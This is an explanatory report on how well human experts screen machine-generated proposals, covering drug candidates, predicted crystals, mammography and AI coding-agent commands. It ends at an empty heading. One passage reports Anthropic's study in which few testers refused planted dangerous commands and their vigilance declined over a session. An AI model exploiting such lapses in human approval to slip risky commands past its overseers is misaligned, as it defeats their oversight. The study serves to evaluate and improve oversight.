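# How well human experts screen large volumes of machine-generated proposals

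## What are experts asked to do when a machine makes the proposals?

Experts who screen machine-generated proposals decide which to accept, reject or examine further. A proposal may be a chemical compound, a new material, a marked region on a medical scan, a code change, or a single command that a software agent is about to run. Chemists and radiologists did this kind of work long before the current generation of AI, but the volume has since grown. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that AI can produce candidate solutions in science and mathematics faster than experts can check them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same problem in companies that evaluate new ideas, and adds that overloaded evaluators rely more on mental shortcuts that disadvantage novel ideas.

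When a machine makes the proposals, the expert's attention is the scarce resource, so it matters how well the expert uses it. Researchers measure this using terms mostly from medical screening and the psychology of perception. The same measure can mean rather different things in different jobs, so this section describes the jobs first.

### Picking, catching, and judging with a suggestion in view

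In drug discovery, experts look for a few good molecules in a mostly bad list. A docking program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of the target protein and scores the fit. Close to 100 billion catalogued molecules are now for sale, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, and investigators typically look at the top 0.01% of a docking run or less. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked 2.6 billion molecules against a receptor involved in inflammation. Score cut-offs and automatic filters left 75,003 of them, which software grouped into 4,839 clusters. The researchers inspected these by eye and chose 327 molecules. Their supplier managed to make 290, and 49 of those (17%) bound to the receptor strongly enough to count as active. Materials scientists face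 a similar list when a model predicts thousands of new crystals.

The software had discarded more than 99.99% of the library before the chemists saw any of it, so they had no chance to select a good molecule that the program had ranked too low.

In code review, by contrast, most proposals are sound, and the reviewer has to stop the few that are not. The same is true of supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by issuing commands. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how carefully users check the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous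 command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic had a stake in the result, because it published the figure to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work.

Radiologists who read scans with AI support examine the image and reach their own judgement about the patient, using the software's score or marked region as one more piece of evidence. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that radiologists working this way in a breast screening programme recalled 6.1% of women for further tests, and that 14.6% of those recalled had cancer.

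These categories overlap. For example, a chemist who can see the docking score while looking at a molecule is also seeing a machine's suggestion.

### The basic measures

Judging whether a reviewer was right requires ground truth, which is a later or independent finding such as a biopsy, a laboratory assay or an attempted synthesis. It also requires defining the target the reviewer is looking for, such as a good compound for a chemist, a fault for a code reviewer or a cancer for a radiologist. Each decision then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the target was present and whether the reviewer reported it.

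| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer selects or flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer leaves it alone | Miss | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity is the share of targets that the reviewer finds. Specificity is the share of non-targets that the reviewer does not select or flag. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are targets. In North American breast screening, it is about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Positive predictive value is the share of selected or flagged cases that are targets. The 17% in the docking study and the 14.6% in the screening programme are both positive predictive values.

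Positive predictive value depends on the reviewer and on the list together. With prevalence *p*:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator tends to swamp the first.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, and an expert passes 80% of the good ones (a sensitivity of 80%) and 10% of the bad ones (a specificity of 90%). The expert sends 80 good candidates and 990 bad ones to the laboratory, so only about 7.5% of those sent are good. Nie and colleagues use the inverse of this proportion, the number of candidates someone must examine for each valid one retained. Here it is about 13.4, compared with 100 without the expert.

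The yield depends mostly on how many bad candidates the expert accepts. If the expert found all 100 good candidates but still accepted 10% of the bad ones, the yield would rise only to 9.2%. Halving the share of bad candidates accepted would instead raise it to nearly 14%.

In a mostly good stream, 20 of 1,000 outputs might be faulty. If the expert catches 12 of the faulty outputs and wrongly stops 49 sound ones, sensitivity to faults is 60% and specificity is 95%. Of the 939 outputs that pass, 8 are faulty, so screening cuts the fault rate from 2% to about 0.85%.

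A reviewer who approves all 1,000 of these outputs is right about 98% of the time. The expert who removed more than half the faults is right 94.3% of the time, and so looks worse. Nie and colleagues point out that where valid solutions are rare, rejecting everything also yields high accuracy. In the first example, where most of the list is bad, it yields 99%, against 89.9% for the expert. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's worth. An assessment has to count the two kinds of error separately and weigh the harm each does. The expert in the second example stopped about four sound outputs for every fault caught, which is worthwhile only if a fault in service does more than four times the harm of a needless stop.

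Approval rates mislead for a related reason, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of this stream. Anthropic reads its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that, because careful users with few bad commands to refuse would have a similar rate. The better evidence comes from the planted commands. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of faults would stop about three of the 20 in the example and leave the fault rate near 1.7%. However, Anthropic's article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check wrongly blocked, so the comparison covers sensitivity but not specificity.

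### The decision threshold

A reviewer can find more targets by getting better at telling them from non-targets or by becoming more willing to say yes. Detection rates alone don't distinguish between these, a criticism *Beyond detection rate* makes of much research on attention. Signal detection theory separates them with a model in which each case gives the reviewer a randomly varying amount of evidence. Targets give more evidence on average, but the distributions for targets and non-targets overlap. The reviewer sets a decision threshold, called the criterion, and says yes to any case with evidence above it.

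In the simplest version both distributions are bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures the ability to discriminate:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Psychologists call *d′* "sensitivity", but in medicine that word means the share of targets found. Here *d′* is called "discrimination", and "sensitivity" has its medical meaning.

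The expert with the 10,000 candidates has a *d′* of about 2.1. Suppose this expert becomes stricter and passes only 1% of the bad candidates. If the expert's ability to tell good candidates from bad stays the same, the model predicts that 42 of the 100 good ones get through instead of 80. The shortlist shrinks from 1,070 to 141, and its yield rises from 7.5% to about 30%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how expensive tests are and how much it matters to miss a good candidate. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer's threshold is flexible and can move with the payoffs for hits and false alarms.

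### What shifts an expert's decisions

The threshold also shifts unintentionally when targets are rare, and observers then miss a larger share of them. This is called the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with rare targets (1–30% of trials) and searches with targets on roughly half the trials. When targets were rare, observers were far more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Smaller studies found more extreme shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. Professionals are also affected. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that expert mammographers missed a much higher share of the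 same cancers in ordinary clinical work than in a session where half the cases were cancers.

The arithmetic above wrongly treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the expert. If a company tests its reviewers on a set in which half the items are faulty, it should expect them to catch a smaller share of the faults when they review a stream in which only 2% are.

People also detect less the longer they keep at a monotonous watching task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the debate since then over whether people discriminate less well, become more reluctant to respond, or stop attending for stretches. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like a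 vigilance decrement, but the classic experiments used brief signals that people miss if they look away, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked.

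We can attribute an error to the machine only if we know what the person would have done alone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included a control condition with no computer alerts. Compared with that condition, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to warn of an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no system.

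Expertise gives limited protection against automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

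### Why ground truth is uneven across fields

Breast screening has unusually good ground truth, because a missed cancer is usually found later. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* counts a cancer diagnosed within 24 months of a negative screen (an "interval cancer") as a miss. The length of this window is a convention, and Taiwan's national programme uses 12 months (*Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*). A shorter window tends to make the same readers look more sensitive.

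Readers are also not to blame for every interval cancer. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that when specialists re-examined the earlier mammograms, about 35% of these cancers were visible. It also reports that interval cancers make up 28–33% of all cancers among women who attend screening. If the share is 30%, readers would find 70% of all cancers in these women, and about 87% of those that were visible at the time.

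Rejected compounds are not recovered in this way. Rachman and colleagues got results for the 290 molecules they tested but learned nothing about the roughly 4,500 clusters they passed over, so their study yields a positive predictive value but no sensitivity. In the first worked example, a laboratory that tested the 1,070 shortlisted candidates would find 80 good ones but could not tell whether there were another 20 or another 200 among the rejected candidates.

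Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a bank that sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. A closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias. If doctors perform the definitive test only on people with a positive first result, most misses go undetected, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the first test's sensitivity then looks too high and its specificity too low.

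Even after testing, whether a compound counts as "good" depends on the cut-off. The 49 actives had a binding constant of 15 micromolar or less (lower means tighter binding). With a cut-off of 1 micromolar, only 10 would count, and the chemists' success rate would drop from 17% to about 3%.

Software is probably the worst placed of these fields to check whether reviewers were right, and machines now write more of its code. A defect may lie dormant for years, or cause a failure that nobody traces back to the change that introduced it or to the person who approved that change. Researchers can get around this by planting faults, as Anthropic did, because they then know the right answer in advance. But planted faults are less realistic. An obviously dangerous command is easier to spot than a subtle error in logic, so the catch rate for planted faults may not hold for naturally occurring ones.

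## How well do chemists pick drug candidates from long lists?

Medicinal chemists, who design and modify drug molecules, have screened lists of compounds for decades. Few studies check their choices in the laboratory, because making and testing every compound is expensive. Most instead compare chemists with one another or with their own earlier choices. These comparisons have found a good deal of inconsistency, but only laboratory tests can show how often the chemists were right.

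### How far chemists agree

Chemists at the drug company Pharmacia used to review the compounds it was thinking of buying and remove any they disliked. In 2002, when about 22,000 compounds needed review, Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram split them into 11 lists of about 2,000 and secretly added the same 250 compounds to every list (*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, 2004). A very experienced senior chemist had already rejected all 250. The 13 chemists who took part, most of whom reviewed two lists, were not very consistent in what they rejected. *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* reports that only 24% of the compounds one chemist rejected were also rejected by another.

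That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If every chemist rejected a random 24% of the planted compounds, any two of them would share about 24% of their rejections. If each rejected only 5%, the same overlap would show considerable shared judgement. The planted compounds also differ from the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test because the senior chemist's verdict on them was an opinion. Still, Lajiness and colleagues point out that rejecting one compound effectively removes others with a similar structure from consideration.

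*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) studied 19 chemists at three Novartis sites. The chemists went through eight batches of about 500 fragments, which are small molecules that can be built up into larger, drug-like ones, and picked those they would be willing to follow up if a test showed binding. They saw each fragment's structure, its size and an estimate of how well it dissolves in fat, but no biological data, and nobody told them how many to pick. To check the chemists' consistency, the researchers put 227 fragments in more than one batch.

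Individual chemists passed between 7% and 97% of the fragments, with an average of 45%. Each chemist's share varied little from batch to batch, so their thresholds were very different but consistent. Their stated strategies explain much of the spread. Chemists who said they selected only the best fragments passed 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst passed 61%.

The researchers then compared the selections on a scale from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). Chemists' choices had an average similarity of 0.52 with their own earlier choices and 0.28 with each other's. Derek Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist, describes less consistent choices in a trade magazine column. In a study he does not name, chemists received the same lists again after some months, apparently without noticing, and differed from their own earlier picks about as much as from their colleagues'.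 The Novartis figures are better evidence, and they show that individual chemists have stable preferences, though their choices also vary a lot.

At least 75% of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, accepting 1% and rejecting 7%. Kutchukian and colleagues infer that the chemists agreed mostly about bad fragments. But if 19 people each passed a random 45% of the fragments, at least 75% of them would agree on about 3%, and nearly all of those would be rejections because each person rejects more fragments than they pass. So the chemists did share some judgement, but the larger share of rejections is weaker evidence that they agreed mostly about bad fragments than it seems.

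Chemists also misjudged how they chose. They reported using about eight criteria on average. The researchers predicted each chemist's selections with two kinds of statistical model, which needed an average of only 2.1 and 1.6 types of information. One chemist listed several criteria but left out size, which was the most important in both models. Chemists who relied on the same property often had opposite preferences about it. For example, one favoured molecules with one or two separate rings and another disfavoured them.

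Limitations of the method do not fully explain the low count, since the models could recover at least four criteria from simulated choosers. However, they predicted the real chemists' choices imperfectly, so a chemist may have occasionally used other criteria that the models missed. Using few criteria is not necessarily bad. Kutchukian and colleagues cite research in which simple rules predicted outcomes better than regression models that used all the information.

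### Does disagreement mean that chemists are wrong?

Inconsistency limits how accurate chemists can be. If two people, or one person on two occasions, give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of those answers is wrong. So if a chemist reverses 20% of decisions on a second look, the chemist's average accuracy over both looks can't be higher than 90%.

Even a perfectly consistent chemist could be consistently wrong, and so could the whole profession. Lowe gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that has treated millions of patients. It is a small, odd-looking molecule from a class few chemists have worked on, and he has no doubt that he would cross it off a list if he didn't know what it was. He also warns that when each of several chemists can veto a compound, the compounds left tend to have the safest and most boring structures.

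Disagreement between chemists is also evidence of error only if there is one right answer, and in the Novartis study there wasn't. The chemists said which fragments they would be willing to develop, and several starting points can lead to a drug for the same target. A chemist who is good at a particular kind of synthesis may be right to accept a fragment that a colleague is right to decline. The similarity of 0.28 between chemists is therefore weak evidence of error. The similarity of 0.52 between a chemist's own answers to the same question is stronger evidence, because the chemist's skills were the same both times.

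Chemists who would rank the compounds identically can also disagree because they pass different shares of the list. If one passes the best 13% and another passes the best 61%, they disagree on 48% of the list. Chris Lipinski, who devised a widely used rule of thumb for drug-like molecules, told Chemistry World that agreement might have been better if chemists had been asked first whether a molecule raised any concern, and then whether the problem looked fixable. The study did not test this, but it is plausible, because one chemist may reject a molecule for a flaw that another has noticed and expects to repair.

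The list probably lowered agreement too, because many of the easy cases were already gone. Before the chemists saw it, Novartis had removed fragments with known undesirable features and used models of chemists' preferences to help choose the rest.

A later Novartis study, *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), showed chemists two molecules at a time and asked them to choose one, so a strict chemist could not reject more molecules than a lenient one. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In two trial rounds, kappa was 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists, and about 0.6 between a chemist's first and second answers to the same pair. Differences in strictness therefore cannot fully explain why chemists disagree, because they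 also rank molecules differently.

Chemists seem to agree more on narrower questions. Kutchukian and colleagues cite a study in which chemists judged how easily compounds could be synthesised, and the squared correlation between their scores was 0.73 to 0.84. In an experiment described in *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity*, eight chemists scored 100 compounds for ease of synthesis. Their average error was around 10%, but their scores for some compounds varied by up to 70%.

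### Picking by eye and picking by score

The most direct laboratory test of human picking comes from a docking screen published in 2019. The researchers docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain, and grouped the high scorers into clusters of similar molecules. They chose 124 molecules by eye from the 1,000 top-ranked clusters, looking for good contacts with the receptor and avoiding molecules that would have to twist into a strained shape to fit. They chose another 114 from the same ranks by docking score alone.

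About 24% of the molecules in each group were hits, meaning they displaced more than half of a competing molecule from the receptor at a concentration of 10 micromolar. The hits that people chose by eye tended to be more potent: 44% bound at concentrations below 1 micromolar, compared with 27% of those chosen by score. The most potent molecule in the whole screen, which acted at 180 picomolar (0.00018 micromolar), was a human pick.

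The equal hit rates suggest that inspection added little to the chemists' ability to tell binders from non-binders. Hit rates were roughly flat among the best-scoring molecules, at 22% to 26%, so the molecules picked by score were close to an ordinary sample of the list the chemists chose from. A reviewer whose picks bind no more often than the list as a whole has a discrimination (*d′*) of zero. However, with groups this small, the difference in hit rates is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for the chemists.

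The potency result is more encouraging but rests on even fewer molecules. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 of 30 hits picked by eye and 7 of 27 picked by score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, testing 100 molecules picked by eye would yield about 11 that bind below 1 micromolar, compared with about 6 or 7 for molecules picked by score. Chemists usually want a few strong binders rather than many weak ones, so potency may be the better measure of their contribution.

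Commenting on the result, Practical Fragments (2019), a blog about drug discovery, said that human performance would probably stay steady while machines kept improving. Later work has mainly shown how many molecules a fair comparison needs. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to resist antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 of them. When they drew smaller samples from these results, the hit rate became stable only with several hundred molecules per sample. Neither group in the D4 comparison was that large.

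The same screen included molecules picked by hand as well as by score. medchemash reports in *Virtual screening. Validated* that the two kinds together had a hit rate of 22.4%, compared with 11.4% in an earlier screen of 99 million molecules. The earlier figure comes from 5 hits among 44 molecules, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 24%. A chemist's success rate is just as uncertain when it is based on a few dozen tested picks.

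People still make the final selection in some of the newest screens. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes how researchers used machine learning to choose which of several billion molecules to dock against another dopamine receptor. They then inspected the best molecule from each of the 1,000 top-ranking clusters by eye and chose 31.

The computer scores against which chemists' picks can be compared are changing. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares docking scores with those of newer AI models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. It uses the lists of tested molecules from the D4 and β-lactamase screens and a third screen. The same lists could be used to test chemists. A panel could judge the molecules without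 knowing the results, and nobody would have to synthesise anything new. Unlike most laboratory studies of chemists' picks, such a test would also show how many of the hits on the list the chemists missed.

### Hit-finding competitions

In the CACHE competitions, teams use any mix of software and human judgement to choose molecules for a new protein target, and an independent laboratory tests them. The first challenge's target was part of a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. According to *Cache*, a report by one of the teams, 73 molecules from 23 teams bound at concentrations below 150 micromolar. The best team had 11 hits, some had none, and the median was two. With so few hits per team, much of the ranking may be due to luck.

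*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to find molecules that bind a coronavirus protein. The laboratory tested 1,739 molecules from 23 teams and confirmed 28 in the first round, or 1.6%. Seven of the nine top-performing teams had said they would inspect molecules by eye before finalising their lists, compared with 3 of the other 14. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time.

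The inspection may not have caused the success. Teams that inspect molecules may also have more experienced chemists or better software, and a team could have inspected its molecules without saying so in its plan. Herasymenko and colleagues draw no firm conclusion and want to see whether the pattern recurs in other challenges.

The paper also describes an excellent compound from an online game in which members of the public build molecules inside a picture of the protein. It bound the protein at about 10 micromolar. However, the players may have included experienced medicinal chemists, and software evaluated the designs before the team submitted them.

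In another part of the contest, every team predicted which of the 1,739 molecules would bind. This is a fairer test than comparing the teams' own lists, because every team judged the same molecules. A workflow based purely on physical simulation found significantly more of the hits than any other. The entrants were computational workflows, so we can't infer from this result how a panel of chemists would have done.

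Selection with very little human judgement can also produce hits. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* describes one team's entry in the second round of the first challenge, where teams looked for variants of molecules already known to bind. The team chose 70 of its 75 candidates solely by computed binding strength. The laboratory obtained and tested 35 of the 75, and 8 (23%) bound, at concentrations between 18 and 230 micromolar. This rate is not comparable with the 1.6% above, because it is much easier to find variants of a known binder that also bind than to find new binders.

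The table lists these results alongside those from the cannabinoid receptor screen by Rachman and colleagues. The differences in the last column are enough to rule out most comparisons between rows.

| Screen | Final selection | Molecules tested | Hit rate | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 receptor | By eye | 124 | About 24% | Displaced over half of a competing molecule at 10 micromolar |
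| D4 receptor | By docking score | 114 | About 24% | Same |
| Cannabinoid-2 receptor | By eye | 290 | 17% | Binding constant of 15 micromolar or less |
| β-lactamase, top-scoring molecules | By eye and by score | 1,296 | 22.4% | Binding constant up to 400 micromolar |
| First CACHE challenge, one team's second round | Almost all by computed binding strength | 35 | 23% | Binding constant below 250 micromolar |
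| Third CACHE challenge, first round | Varied by team | 1,739 | 1.6% | Binding confirmed at several concentrations |

Only the two D4 rows share a target, a set of ranks and an assay.

### Rating molecules that a model has designed

Researchers often ask chemists to rate new molecules designed by generative models. Choung and colleagues trained a model to imitate chemists' preferences, using over 5,000 choices that 35 Novartis chemists made between pairs of molecules. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's ability to predict the preferred molecule rose from 0.6 after 1,000 pairs to more than 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving. The model's ratings of molecules correlated only weakly with standard computed properties, so the chemists' preferences contained information that those properties don't capture.

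It is unclear whether that information helps to find drugs. The researchers used the model to steer a molecule generator and judged by eye that the molecules it rated best looked reasonable. In a more objective check, the model's scores separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had systematically enumerated, but the drugs were larger on average, which may explain part of the separation. When the researchers limited the comparison to smaller molecules, an older measure of drug-likeness also worked well. Approved drugs are also molecules that earlier chemists chose to develop, so a model of chemists' taste should rate them well even if that taste excludes other good candidates.

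In *MolecularCanvas* (2026), two medicinal chemists rated molecules that people had designed with and without help from a language model, without knowing which tool had produced each one. Their ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Unlike the chemists in the 2012 study, they had a stated design goal for each task and criteria such as whether the molecule kept its required core. The result fits the pattern of higher agreement on narrower questions, although two raters are too few to establish it. Nobody tested whether the highly rated molecules worked.

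Ratings are less trustworthy when the chemists know where the answers came from. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), five medicinal chemists rated the output of several language models and of human experts without blinding. They scored the best model almost as high as the human experts overall and slightly higher on creativity (3.9 against 3.8). Expectations about what a machine can do may have influenced such small differences, and no assay can check a creativity rating.

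Developers also want to feed chemists' judgements back into the generator. *FRAGMENTA* (2025) notes that this feedback is often coarse, such as a yes or no, and that comments on a group of molecules tend to be vague. Its system prompts for clarification and then adjusts the generator's objectives. *MADDIE* (2026) presents a team of AI agents for drug discovery and proposes that an expert could steer it with occasional comments, for instance by flagging undesirable structures that software misses.

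Occasional feedback would save the expert's time, but each judgement would have more influence. At Pharmacia, one chemist's rejection removed a compound and its close relatives from a list. If the rejection were instead used as feedback for a generator, it could stop the generator from proposing a whole class of molecules, and the team would never learn whether any of them worked. Making and testing a few rejected molecules would reveal some of the wrong rejections.

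## Can experts tell which machine-predicted materials are worth making?

Medicinal chemists often disagree about which molecules to pick, but suppliers can usually make the ones chosen. Attempts to make predicted crystals fail far more often. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. Only eight formed an ordered crystal of the intended composition, and earlier papers had already reported three of those.

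An expert who could recognise the other 26 in advance would save a laboratory most of its work. Materials scientists have published detailed criticism of machine-made lists, but they have rarely tested how well they can pick out the materials worth making.

### From a predicted crystal to a useful material

The first step in predicting a material is to compute its stability. A program proposes an arrangement of atoms, and a quantum-mechanical method called density functional theory estimates its energy. Researchers compare this with the energies of other compounds of the same elements. If no mixture of those compounds has a lower energy, the crystal lies on the "convex hull" and counts as stable. The result depends on which elements and competing structures experts choose to include. Of the 31 compounds in the 2026 experiment that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one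 and unstable in another.

Next, a chemist has to make the compound, which means choosing ingredients, temperatures and heating times. Computed stability is a rough guide to whether this will work. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad, 2025) examines 44,541 crystals that laboratories have made. About 16% of them lie at least 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull, so a filter with that cut-off would have rejected them.

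The chemist must then identify what the furnace produced. X-rays scattered from the powdered product form a pattern of peaks. In a process called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. An expert judges whether the fit is good enough and whether a known compound would explain the peaks equally well.

Finally, the compound has to do something useful, such as conduct ions in a battery. Researchers have to decide which properties are worth measuring, and some of those properties have no accepted score.

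Disorder causes much of the trouble in the middle two steps. Elements with similar atoms often share positions in a crystal at random, and about half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main database of known inorganic crystals, have some disorder of this kind. The stability calculations assign each atom a fixed place and assume a temperature of absolute zero, so they leave out entropy, which favours mixing in a hot furnace. As a result, a program can list an ordered arrangement as a new crystal when synthesis would produce a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades.

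### DeepMind's list of crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million structures more stable than the known alternatives. DeepMind listed 384,870 of them as stable and called the result an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, both materials chemists with decades of laboratory experience, checked whether the entries were credible, novel and useful.

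They began with a smaller archive of 2,047 entries for which DeepMind had published more detail, and read the first 250 for obvious problems. Some entries were implausible, such as a compound with 30 fluorine atoms for two metal atoms. That ratio breaks the usual rules of valence, and the predicted structure contained loose fluorine molecules. Others were unoriginal, such as a compound of cobalt with terbium, holmium and thulium. It looked new only because the program had put each of the three rare-earth metals in its own position. These metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix, forming a variant of a compound that chemists have made with most of the rare earths.

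Cheetham and Seshadri also found that nearly 42,000 entries on the full list (11%) contain radioactive elements such as plutonium or actinium, which exists only in minute quantities. The four most common symmetry types on the list all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for about 34% of entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%. Artificially ordering similar atoms would produce this kind of discrepancy.

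Finally, they drew ten entries at random from the full list and found a known structure type for each. They concluded that they had not yet found a strikingly novel compound, though they expected the list to contain some. They considered the overall compositions credible.

The counts are reliable because they cover every entry. The random sample of ten is much weaker evidence. Even if all ten entries have known structure types, up to about a quarter of the list, or nearly 100,000 crystals, could have new ones (at 95% confidence). The chemists' reading of 250 entries gives examples of faults but no error rate, because the entries were not a random sample and the chemists did not report how many had no fault.

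A familiar structure is also a poor reason to reject a compound. Cheetham and Seshadri, who criticize DeepMind's claim of novelty, say that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that were already known. A laboratory can't use their criticism to decide which entries to try.

Some machine predictions have proved correct. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, estimates that laboratories had made several hundred of the millions of predicted structures by the time it was published. Laboratories have never attempted most of the others, so the fraction made, a few hundredths of a percent, is not a success rate.

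Cheetham and Seshadri say that checking DeepMind's list by hand is impractical. At ten minutes per entry, one person would need about 32 working years. Software can apply some of the same reasoning faster. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) describes a rule that flags crystals in which similar atoms occupy too many different kinds of position. In a random sample of 5,000 structures from the list, the rule flagged every structure in the least symmetrical class and nearly all in two other classes. By Cheetham and Seshadri's count, these three classes make up 28% of the list.

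However, the rule cannot safely replace an expert. In a database of known and predicted crystals, 84–89% of the crystals recorded by laboratories passed it, compared with 43–66% of the others. A laboratory that applied the rule strictly would therefore have rejected 11–16% of the crystals known to exist.

### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, run by Gerbrand Ceder's group. Its robots mix and heat powders and take X-ray patterns of the products. Software then decides whether each synthesis worked and changes the recipe if it didn't. In 2023 the group reported in Nature that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

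Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton led a re-analysis, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. It concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, the critics found at least one of four kinds of error in 35:

| Problem | Products affected, of 36 |
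|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The crystal model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The group had fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 |

Five of the supposedly new compounds were probably known relatives of the ancient pigment Naples yellow. In some of these, the relevant elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the pattern could hardly have shown whether they were ordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material has to rule out the known ones first, and that A-Lab had looked only for confirmation. They reconstructed the measurements for their own fits from published graphs, and they say these fits are not definitive.

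Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he also conceded that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

The group later re-analysed the patterns by hand and published a correction in Nature (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

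Two groups of specialists examined the same products, and one found no new materials while the other confirmed 90% of the successes. Most of the conflict is about definitions. As Di Gianluca and colleagues point out, the correction counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The 36 successes can therefore be accepted as evidence that the robots made roughly the intended compounds, but not that they made new materials. Anyone scoring an expert's judgement of such a list first has to settle which of these questions the expert is answering.

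The episode also shows that the results of expert checking depend heavily on who does it and how closely they look. The paper had passed peer review at Nature before Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues examined the products one at a time.

### Which predictions come true

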